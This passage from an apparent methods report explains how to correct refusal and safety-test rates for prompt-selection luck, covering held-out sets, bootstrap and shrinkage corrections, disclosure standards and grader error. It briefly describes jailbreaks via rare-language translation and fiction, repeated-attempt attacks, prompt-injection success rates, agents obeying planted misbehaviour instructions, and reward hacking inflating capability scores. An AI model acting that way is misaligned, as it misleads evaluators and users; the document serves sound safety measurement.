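Shrinkage uses a handful of other scores to estimate how much of the winning score is luck. A developer can avoid this estimate by testing the winning prompt on requests that played no part in choosing it. The prompt is already fixed by then, so its score on these held-out requests is right on average. This is true no matter how many prompts the developer tried or how similar they were, even if the developer wrote each one after reading the failures of the last.

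### The price of one held-out set

Suppose the developer in the running example uses 100 of the 200 requests to choose among the 20 prompts and scores the winner on the other 100. The average overstatement drops from 2.6 points to zero, but the standard error rises from 1.54 to 2.18 points because the published rate is computed from half as many requests. The split is still worthwhile, because the typical (root-mean-square) error, which combines bias and noise, is 2.2 points, against 2.7 for the best score on all 200.

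Choosing a prompt using fewer requests also leads to slightly worse choices. Suppose ten prompts have a true rate of 96% and ten have a true rate of 94%. A 96% prompt is chosen a little over 90% of the time with 200 requests and 84% of the time with 100. The average true rate of the deployed prompt falls only from 95.8% to 95.7%.

Holding out half the requests weakens guarantees more. The held-out half would typically contain 5 failures in 100 requests, which gives an exact one-sided 95% upper limit of 10.2% on the failure rate. If the developer instead tests every prompt on all 200 requests and divides the 5% risk of error among the 20 candidates (a union bound), a winner with 5 failures gets a limit of 7.4%. The union bound therefore uses the data better for a short list written in advance. If the developer revised the prompts after seeing exact scores, though, the union bound rises to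 46%, while the held-out limit stays at 10.2%.

Splitting is only necessary when requests are scarce. Only the winning prompt has to be run on the held-out requests, so they add few responses. Testing 20 prompts on 190 requests takes 3,800 of the original 4,000 responses, which leaves 200 for testing the winner on new requests. The standard error is then 1.54 points again, without the bias. Very small held-out sets are too imprecise. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused items removed the average bias but left single estimates about 6 points off. A held-out set also works only once, because anyone who rewrites the prompt after a bad result has used those requests for selection.

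### Averaging over many splits

With a single split, the result depends on which requests land in which half. The developer can swap the halves and average the two scores, which brings the standard error back to about 1.6 points when all the prompts are equally good. But the developer will often select a different prompt from each half, so the average estimates how well the selection rule performs, not how well the prompt that users will get performs.

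Zhang and colleagues built a protocol called SIREN on this idea, published in May 2026 and revised in November. It starts when the search for prompts is over:

1. The developer freezes a shortlist of prompts and sets aside a pool of items that the search never used.
2. The developer splits this pool at random into two halves and scores every prompt on the first half.
3. These scores give each prompt a weight, with higher weights for better scores.
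4. The developer takes the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the second half.
5. The developer repeats this for ten random splits and averages the results.

The weight of prompt k is

exp(Sₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ/τ),

where Sₖ is its score on the first half, between 0 and 1, and τ is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature puts nearly all the weight on the top scorer, and a high one spreads it evenly. The weighted average is the expected score of a developer who picks one prompt at random, using the weights as probabilities.

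SIREN gets its confidence intervals from a multiplier bootstrap. Each item's result in the second half enters the average directly, and its result in the first half shifts the weights. SIREN adds up both effects for each item, subtracts the average over items, multiplies each remainder by a random standard normal draw, and sums the products. Repeating this with new draws 2,000 times shows how much the estimate would vary with different items, without rerunning the search.

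This calculation needs weights that change smoothly with the scores. If the developer takes the top scorer, a tiny change in one score usually leaves the winner unchanged, so the computed effect on the choice is zero, even though the winner sometimes changes. Zhang and colleagues simulated two prompts of slightly different quality and found that intervals contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time, instead of 95%, when the top scorer was chosen, and between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time with smooth weights.

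The cleanest evidence for SIREN comes from simulations in which all prompts are equally good, because the true rate is then the same whichever prompt is chosen. With 20 prompts and 500 items, the best raw score was too high by 3.7 points on average, and SIREN's estimate by 0.1. With 50 prompts, an ordinary 95% interval around the best raw score contained the true rate only 49.3% of the time. In 94% of trials, a team that had tried 50 prompts had a higher best raw score than an equally good team that had tried three.

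### When the reference is nearly an average

On real data, SIREN's advantage looks even larger. Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for 11 open-weight models on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They used random search with four computing budgets, kept ten prompts each time, and scored them on 1,251 other questions. Averaged over the 44 combinations of model and budget, the winning prompt's raw score was 3.06 points above the reference value, while SIREN's estimate was 0.01 points below it.

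However, the reference is the expected result of SIREN's own soft rule, which weights prompts almost equally at the temperature used here, τ = 1. A prompt that scores four points higher than another gets only exp(0.04), or 1.04, times the other's weight. The reference is therefore close to the average score of the shortlist. The winner's score can exceed the reference because of luck, but also because the winner is better than the average prompt.

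Another method in the same comparison helps to separate luck from the effect of comparing the winner with a different target. It also uses ten random splits, but picks the top scorer on one half and scores it on the other. The resulting score has no selection bias, yet it was 2.25 points above the reference. Luck therefore accounts for roughly 0.8 of the 3.06 points in the raw score's gap, and the different target accounts for the other 2.25, about three quarters of the total. The difference between the raw score and the split score was also 0.7 to 0.9 points in the other three sets of experiments, which used law questions, the prompt-optimization toolkit DSPy, or both.

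The mismatch was large for Qwen2.5-7B, which at the smallest budget scored 32.3% under the repeated hard choice, 21.3% under SIREN and 32.5% with its untuned default prompt. A developer reading SIREN's figure would conclude that tuning had lowered the score by 11 points, but under the hard choice the drop was only 0.2 points. SIREN's figure is lower because it reflects a prompt drawn nearly at random from a list that includes bad ones, which nobody would do when deploying a model.

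Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and, in an appendix, compare each method with its own target. Across the 176 combinations in this comparison, the winner's raw score was 0.22 points too high and SIREN's estimate was 0.05 points too low. Their mean absolute errors were nearly the same, at 0.22 and 0.24 points. Each method agreed with the reference in 165 cases on whether tuning had helped.

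But this second comparison probably makes the raw score look too good. It simulates new tests by redrawing questions from the table of observed results, and its target for each chosen prompt is the prompt's average in that same table. Any luck a prompt had on the 1,251 questions is therefore counted as part of its true value. The held-out methods, which choose on one half and score on the other, gave results 0.44 to 0.66 points below these targets, as one would expect if the targets still contained some luck.

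In a further experiment, the researchers tuned prompts for Qwen3-8B on law questions, with five development samples and two runs on each, and tested the results on 200 new questions. The prompts the search returned averaged 35.2%, and the soft rule averaged 34.4%. SIREN's estimate from one run was 34.96%. The difference between that run's soft rule and the returned prompts was −0.47 points, with a 95% interval from −2.98 to 1.89. The test was too small to show whether the soft rule approximates the actual choice to within the one-point margin set in advance.

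Nested cross-validation, also tried in the same setting, repeats the entire search for each split of the data and tests the result on the part left out. It estimates the average rate of the whole procedure, but it took 20 complete reruns of the search for one model and one budget. SIREN needs only one search, but its estimates were 0.66 points higher than the soft rule's results on the left-out questions.

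In the running example, with ten prompts at 96% and ten at 94%, SIREN at τ = 1 would report about 95.0%, while the model refuses 95.8% of new requests on average with the winning prompt. A lower temperature would bring SIREN's target closer to the winner's rate. To give a prompt with a four-point lead 20 times the weight, τ would have to be about 0.013. But the bootstrap treats the weights as nearly linear in the scores, which requires the noise in a score to be well below τ. With 100 requests that noise is 0.022, so the developer would need many more requests to use such a low τ.

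These experiments also included PromptEval, which fits a parameter for every prompt and every item. With only 5% of the responses, its top estimate on mathematics with DSPy was about 8 points below the reference, whereas plain maximum likelihood would have exaggerated the best prompt's score. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low estimates to shrinkage. With 20% of the responses or more, the estimates were 1.3 to 2 points above the reference, much like the winner's raw score.

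### Measuring the luck by resampling

A developer who wants to use every item to choose a prompt can estimate the bias and subtract it. The standard tool is the bootstrap, which treats the observed items as the whole population and draws new tests from them. The developer knows every candidate's score on this artificial population, so they can measure how much luck contributed to the winner's score in each simulated test.

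Xu and colleagues adapted this to leaderboards in a method called RULER. It draws m of the N tasks with replacement, keeping all the models' results on a task together, and finds the winner on the drawn tasks. After thousands of repetitions, the estimated bias is

√(m/N) × average of [ winner's score on the drawn tasks − the same model's score on all N tasks ].

The ordinary bootstrap draws as many tasks as the full test contains (m = N), and it underestimates the bias when candidates are tied. Suppose two equally good prompts score 94% and 97% by chance. The simulated tests reproduce the three-point gap as if it were a real difference, so the 94% prompt wins too few of them. Drawing fewer tasks makes each simulated test noisier, so the chance gap has less effect on which prompt wins. Multiplying the estimated bias by √(m/N) then adjusts it to the full test size. RULER uses m = N^0.9, which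 is 268 for a test of 500 tasks.

How much this helps is easy to work out for equally good candidates with independent normal errors. In units where one observed score has variance 1, the drawing adds variance N/m. A simulated winner owes its lead to both kinds of luck in proportion to their variances, but only the added luck appears inside the brackets. The share of the bias that the correction removes is therefore

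1 / √(1 + m/N).

The ordinary bootstrap removes 71% of the bias, and drawing 268 of 500 tasks removes 81%. Resampling removes nearly all of the bias only when the resample size m is tiny compared with the number of tasks N. This is why, in Xu and colleagues' proof, the leading part of the bias disappears only if m/N goes to zero as the test grows.

They applied RULER to 14 benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 models and 500 tasks, the two tied leaders fell from 79.2% to 78.3%. This 0.90-point adjustment is an average over the two tied positions, and the adjustment for first place alone is 1.12 points. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.90 points. Across the 14 benchmarks, first-place adjustments ranged from 0.09 points on a test with 988 prompts to 3.86 points on one with 50 tasks.

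To check the corrections, they ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half, 200 times per benchmark. The average size of the first-place error fell from 2.38 points to 0.73. The corrections were less accurate on individual benchmarks. On the instruction-following part of LiveBench, with 25 tasks in each half, the error only fell from 7.8 points to 3.2. On airline customer service, the method subtracted 1.6 points too much.

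In a simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified, the models' true scores are known, so the other methods can be compared directly with shrinkage. The method in the last row uses repeated splits differently from SIREN. It measures how far the score of the winner on one half drops on the other half, and averages this drop over 200 splits. It then multiplies the average by √½, to allow for each half being smaller than the full test, and subtracts the result from the full score.

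| Correction | Average overstatement left (points) | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Empirical Bayes | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Rescaled drop between halves | 0.06 | 1.64 |

Empirical Bayes did worst of the four corrections, but the setting was unfavourable to it. Xu and colleagues fitted one beta distribution to 173 models that range from weak to excellent. This wide spread makes the method shrink the nearly tied leaders very little, as happens when a list of 20 prompts includes broken ones. When all 20 prompts are equally good, empirical Bayes does better than the m-out-of-N bootstrap. Under the normal approximation, it leaves about 0.3 of the original 2.9 points of optimism, while the bootstrap leaves about 0.6.

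The typical errors in the table differ much less than the average biases, because no correction removes the luck that varies from test to test.

### Resampling prompts instead of models

Prompts from the same developer tend to fail on the same requests. Resampling whole requests preserves this correlation, so the developer doesn't have to estimate it first, as they would with empirical Bayes. However, resampling requires the result of every prompt on every request, including the prompts that weren't selected.

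When refusal rates are near 100%, the correction leaves more uncorrected than the normal approximation suggests, because a drawn score can't exceed 100%. In the running example, m is 117, and a direct calculation with binomial counts gives an average correction of about 1.8 points, leaving 0.9 of the 2.6 points.

Smaller resamples do worse here, although they work better for tied models with scores around 50% or 75%. With m = 14, several prompts get perfect scores in nearly every simulated test, and the correction shrinks to about 1.2 points. If all 20 prompts had a true rate of 99%, the usual m of 117 would remove only about 0.4 points of the nearly 1-point bias.

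RULER corrects too much when one model is clearly better. For two models with true rates of 50% and 60% on 500 tasks, the bias is less than 0.01 points, but RULER subtracted 0.18 points on average. For a dangerous-capability score or an attack success rate, this overcorrection makes the model look slightly safer than it is.

Requests written from the same template violate the assumption that items are independent. Xu and colleagues tested how much this matters by letting related tasks vary together. The first-place adjustment barely changed on SWE-bench Verified, from 1.12 to 1.16 points. On telecom customer service it rose from 0.18 to 1.05 points, but that figure is very uncertain because there were only three groups of tasks. A developer whose harmful requests come in families of related items should draw whole families rather than individual requests.

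The more serious limit is that the method assumes a fixed list of prompts. Xu and colleagues name adaptive submissions and selective reporting as sources of bias that it doesn't cover. When a developer revises prompts in response to failures, redrawing the requests can't produce the prompts that different requests would have led to. Testing on held-out requests avoids this problem.

### Intervals for the winner and sets of possible winners

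In *Inference on Winners* (2024), the economists Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey draw inferences about the winning candidate by treating the fact that it won as part of the data. Xu and colleagues describe this family of methods as conditioning on the selection event, and object that each selection rule needs its own derivation.

When scores are independent and have normal errors, the highest score follows a normal curve cut off at the runner-up's score, because the winning prompt must have scored above it. The corrected rate is the true rate that would make the winner's observed score the median of that truncated curve. If the winner refuses 99% of the 200 requests and the runner-up 97.5%, each with a standard error of 1.54 points, the corrected rate is 98.5%. If the runner-up instead refuses 98.5%, one request fewer than the winner, the corrected rate drops to 96.1%.

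A narrow win is weak evidence of how good the winner is, so the interval widens. For the one-refusal lead, the 95% interval runs from about 81% to 100%. Andrews and colleagues therefore also propose hybrid intervals that limit this widening, but their guarantee holds on average over possible winners instead of for each one.

Multiple comparisons with the best serve a different purpose, which is to identify the candidates that might truly be the best. *The Leaderboard Lottery* applies this method to language models. It resamples the test questions, compares all the models on the same draws, and returns a set that contains the best model with at least 95% confidence. On data calibrated to the Open LLM Leaderboard, the reported winner was truly the best only 0–58% of the time, depending on the task. The 95% sets contained 8 to 35 models.

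*Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) describes a related calculation that tests every pair of models in both directions and corrects for the number of tests. One version uses only the items on which the two models in a pair differ, and tests whether one model wins more of these than chance would explain. The paper's hardest test uses models known to be tied.

In the running example, the best and worst of the 20 equal prompts fail on about 5 and 16 requests. If no request fails under both prompts, a one-sided test of this pair alone gives a p-value of 0.013, which looks convincing. Comparing all 20 prompts this way takes 380 tests, and the strictest correction for that many tests requires a p-value below 0.00013, so it correctly finds no significant difference between the two prompts.

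Such a set can change how a developer chooses a prompt, although it doesn't correct the scores. If all 20 prompts remain in the set, the developer loses little by picking the cheapest, and choosing by price also avoids the selection bias.

### Choosing a method

When new requests are available, testing the winning prompt on them is better than any correction, because it needs no assumption about how the prompt was found. When they aren't, the best correction depends mostly on how much the candidates differ in quality. Shrinkage works well for a fixed list of similar prompts, while resampling works better for a list that mixes strong and weak ones, provided the rates aren't close to 100%.

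| Method | Data needed | Main assumption | What it estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out items | Items unused in writing or choosing prompts | Same source as the requests of interest | Fresh-data rate of the chosen prompt | Noisy if small, and good for one use |
| Nested cross-validation | Items and many reruns of the search | An automatic, repeatable search | Average rate of the whole procedure | High cost, and no rate for the one prompt shipped |
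| SIREN | All shortlisted prompts' results on a separate pool | Smooth weights and little noise relative to τ | Rate of a weighted random pick | Close to the shortlist's average at τ = 1 |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | Every candidate's result on every item | Fixed list, independent items | Average bias of the top score | Too weak near 100%, too strong for clear winners |
| Rescaled drop between halves | Every candidate's result on every item | Bias falls with the square root of n | Average bias of the top score | More variable than the bootstrap correction |
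| Empirical Bayes | Every candidate's score and the size of its noise | True rates follow one simple distribution | Fresh-data rate of the chosen prompt | Broken or exceptional prompts distort it |
| Inference on winners | All scores and their correlations | Normal errors, known rule for choosing | Fresh-data rate of the chosen prompt, with an interval | Very wide intervals after a narrow win |
| Multiple comparisons with the best | Every candidate's result on every item | Fixed list, independent items | Set of prompts that may be the best | No correction of the score |

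## What must be disclosed before a selected rate can be corrected?

Held-out tests, shrinkage and resampling all require records that developers have but outside readers usually don't. Suppose a company reports only that its model, with its system prompt, refused 195 of 200 harmful requests (97.5%). To correct that rate for selection, a reader needs to know how many prompts the company tried, whether it chose among them using the same 200 requests, and how much the prompts' scores varied.

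### One published rate, four possible searches

The table assumes that the company wrote all its prompts in advance and chose the winner by its results on the 200 published requests. The middle column gives the exact binomial limit on the failure rate, with the 5% risk of error divided among the prompts. The last column gives the true failure rate at which the winner would have 5 or fewer failures half of the time, in the pessimistic case where all the prompts are equally good and their errors are independent.

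| Prompts tried (K) | 95% upper limit on the winner's failure rate | Typical failure rate if all prompts are equally good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 6.9% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 8.4% | 6.7% |
| 1,000 | 9.8% | 8.2% |

If only one prompt was tried, the reader can roughly trust the reported failure rate of 2.5% and rule out anything much above 5%. With ten prompts, the true rate could easily be twice the reported one, though 7% is still unlikely. With 100, the reader can't rule out a rate three times as high as reported. With 1,000, the reader can conclude little more than that the model refuses nine requests in ten. The true rate could still be 2.5% in every row, because the selected prompt may really be better than the others.

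A reader who doesn't know K can instead ask how many prompts the company could have tried before the results stopped supporting a particular claim. If the company tried at most 50 prompts, the 195 refusals support the claim that fewer than 8% of requests get through, but they don't support a claim of fewer than 5% even for a single prompt fixed in advance.

The number of prompts is little help unless the company also explains how it used the requests. If it scored the winning prompt on 200 new requests, the first row applies no matter how many prompts it tried. If it rewrote each prompt after seeing the previous prompt's score, none of the rows applies, and 20 rounds of rewriting would raise the limit to 46%.

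A best estimate of the winner's rate uses the other prompts' scores, which the limits don't. Suppose the company tried 20 prompts, written in advance, with an average refusal rate of 95%. If their scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, chance alone could explain the differences, and empirical Bayes lowers the winner's rate from 97.5% to 95.0%. If the standard deviation is 2.0 points, it lowers the rate only to 96.0%. The company should expect 50 harmful answers per 1,000 requests in the first case and 40 in the second.

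The most useful disclosure would be a table showing whether the model refused each request with each prompt. For 20 prompts and 200 requests, that is 4,000 yes-or-no entries. A reader could use the table to calculate the spread of the scores and how often the prompts fail on the same requests. The company could leave out the wording of the prompts and requests, so it wouldn't have to reveal anything useful to attackers.

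### What reporting standards ask for

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. They consulted 23 experts and wrote 28 criteria. Most criteria set a minimum for partial credit and require further details for full credit. The information must appear in the model report itself, even if the developer has published it elsewhere.

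Several of the criteria would help a reader judge a selected score. Developers should report the number of test items, the number of runs, and confidence intervals. If they used only part of a test, they should explain how they chose the items. They should also give results under important variations, such as different safeguards or tools, partly because this discourages "cherry-picking".

An invented report that McCaslin and colleagues use as a model answer shows how such details help. Over ten runs, a model averages 47.3% with a standard deviation of 8.2 points, and its best run scores 68.8%. If the ten runs were equally good, the best would average about 60% and would reach 68.8% by chance only about 4% of the time. The best run used slightly different wording, so the reader has some reason to think that the wording helped, which the best score alone would not provide.

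But the criteria for elicitation and performance don't require developers to report the number of prompts tried. For full credit, developers must describe how they designed their prompts, which could mean giving the number or just a general account. They also don't have to say whether they excluded the items used for tuning from the final score. In another model answer, evaluators develop their prompts on "a representative subset of items", and it's unclear whether those items also count toward the final result. A developer could follow this example closely and readers still couldn't tell which row of the table applies.

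*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) compared the standard with three reports that predate it, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of 23 criteria, at least one report fully met eight and partly met another eight. No report met the remaining seven, which included a full description of elicitation. All three companies used versions of the same virology test, but only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for it.

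The version of a test can matter as much as the prompt. OpenAI reported that o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on the virology test when they had to pick one correct answer. When the test's developers required the models to select every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may withhold details of elicitation because those details could help attackers or have commercial value. They recommend showing the details to an independent organization, which can then publicly vouch for the work. A company could do the same with the number of prompts it tried. The comparison covers only three reports from spring 2025, and the researchers had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time.

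OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that outside evaluators disclose the claim being tested, the tasks, the system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for invalid results. The budget includes attempts and retries on a task, which are different from the prompts an evaluator tried before choosing one. The recommended disclosures don't include the number of candidate prompts, error bars or whether held-out items were used. For comparisons between models, though, the playbook recommends test setups "chosen up front", which would prevent evaluators from choosing a setup by its results.

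### Two system cards from September 2026

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a harmless-response rate of 99.53% (± 0.08 points) with the claude.ai system prompt. The margin for the rate without a system prompt is ± 0.73 points. The section on these tests describes the prompt as a "near-final" version of the one used at launch, but doesn't state how many versions Anthropic compared, how many single requests it used, or whether it held any requests out.

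Not knowing how many prompts were tried matters less when the error margin is this small. If ± 0.08 is a 95% margin, the standard error is about 0.04 percentage points. Choosing the best of 1,000 equally good prompts would then lower the reported failure rate by only about 0.13 points, from about 0.6% to 0.47%. This assumes that Anthropic didn't keep revising the prompt on the same requests.

The tests of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm are much less precise. With the same system prompt, the model responded appropriately in 94% of them, with a margin of 7 points. Choosing the best of only five equally good prompts could inflate that rate by about 4 points, and the true failure rate would then be about 10% instead of 6%.

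OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% confidence intervals for refusal rates on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Half of the prompts come from an automated attacker that OpenAI didn't use to generate training data, which tests whether the model has learned to resist more than the attacks it trained on. This doesn't show whether OpenAI used these prompts to choose between versions of the model, which could also inflate the rates. The section reporting the rates doesn't give the number of versions compared.

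Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI mentions a search without giving its size. In one test, agents could read a message board containing instructions to misbehave. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI writes that it "repeatedly revised" the test to provoke this behaviour. If it made those revisions while watching Sol's results, selection may have contributed to the 52%. To judge how much, a reader would need to know how many revisions OpenAI made and which model's results guided them.

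### Grading errors persist on new requests

Testing the winning prompt on new requests removes the luck in its score but not the grader's mistakes.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of attack on three small open models, using the same 50 requests each time. One attack translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data, such as Zulu and Hmong. Its success rate was 96.0% when any response without a listed refusal phrase counted as a success, 62.7% when a trained classifier scored the responses, and 2.7% when a Qwen3 language model judged how specific and convincing they were.

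Many of the responses weren't harmful answers. For one model, 31 of the 50 final responses just translated the request back into English. But the Qwen3 grader wasn't always the strictest. For an attack based on fictional scenarios, it gave a success rate of 37.3%, while the classifier gave 0%. Nguyen and colleagues didn't check the graders against independent human labels, so 2.7% may not be the correct rate either. Still, the 93-point difference between graders is far larger than the selection bias in any example so far.

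A grader's error rates determine how far the reported rate is from the true one. Let f be the true share of responses that are harmful, s the share of harmful responses that the grader catches, and e the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. Then

reported failure rate = s × f + e × (1 − f).

If a grader catches only half of the harmful responses and never flags a harmless one, a true failure rate of 5% would be measured as 2.5%. The company would report an average of 195 refusals in 200 even without any selection, and a test on new requests would seem to confirm that rate.

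This grader would agree with a perfect human grader on 97.5% of responses, so a high percentage of agreement proves little. McCaslin and colleagues ask for a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance. Here it would be about 0.66, which does reveal a problem, but it doesn't show whether the grader misses harmful responses or flags harmless ones. To correct the rate, a reader needs both error rates:

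f = (reported failure rate − e) / (s − e).

When failures are rare, small changes in how often the grader wrongly flags harmless responses can greatly change the corrected rate. Suppose the reported failure rate is 2.5% and the grader catches 80% of harmful responses. The corrected rate is 1.9% if the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, but 0.6% if it wrongly flags 2%. Anthropic describes its grading as deliberately conservative. It counts some responses as failures because they contain procedural detail, even when they discourage drug use, so its published failure rates may be too high for a reader with a narrower definition of harm.

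Models can also earn credit by exploiting a flaw in a task or its scoring, which is called reward hacking. In an example from OpenAI's guidance, METR's tests of GPT-5.4 first suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After reviewers removed the successes that came from reward hacking, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

### Users can ask more than once

Most refusal tests collect one response to each request, so they can't show how often a user would succeed by retrying, even after a perfect correction for selection. Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests on the first attempt. If every request has a 5% chance of getting through each time, about 40% of requests will get through at least once in ten independent attempts. If one request in 20 always gets through and the others never do, the figure stays at 5%.

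Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2, an older open model, each of the 50 requests 100 times without changing the wording. With a single response per request, the success rate had been zero under all three graders. With 100 responses, the share of requests with at least one success was 100% by the phrase check, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the Qwen3 grader. One researcher read the responses and informally estimated the share at 42%.

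Some of the rise comes from accumulated grading errors. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, it will report at least one success for 39.5% of requests after 50 harmless responses to each. The phrase check counted some incoherent text as success. The result shows that a rate of zero on single responses doesn't rule out success after many attempts, but it comes from one small model and doesn't show how often repetition works on current models.

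Using 1,810 prompt-injection attacks collected by Gray Swan, OpenAI estimates the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also charts the rates for one and ten attempts, so readers can see how quickly the risk grows.

### Test requests and real use

A corrected rate applies only to new requests from the same source as the test. OpenAI built one set of safety tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Those tests can show whether a new model has improved on hard cases, but they would overestimate how often it fails in ordinary use.

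Rates also vary by subject. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 99.90% of single harmful requests about child safety and 99.30% of those posing a risk of suicide or self-harm, compared with 94.67% across all subjects. A company whose users ask mostly about one subject therefore can't rely on the overall rate. If it had a rate for each subject, it could average them, weighting each by that subject's share of its own harmful requests.

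Conversation length matters too. On suicide and self-harm, again without a system prompt, the model behaved appropriately in 60% of longer conversations, with a margin of 14 points. This isn't directly comparable with the 99.30% for single requests, because the longer tests use a simulated user who gradually steers the model toward a harmful outcome, and the grading rules differ. But a company whose users have long conversations shouldn't use the higher figure as its forecast.

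OpenAI also ran a test closer to real use, simulating Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI advises against treating this as a direct measure of safety for outside customers, because customers use the model differently from staff.
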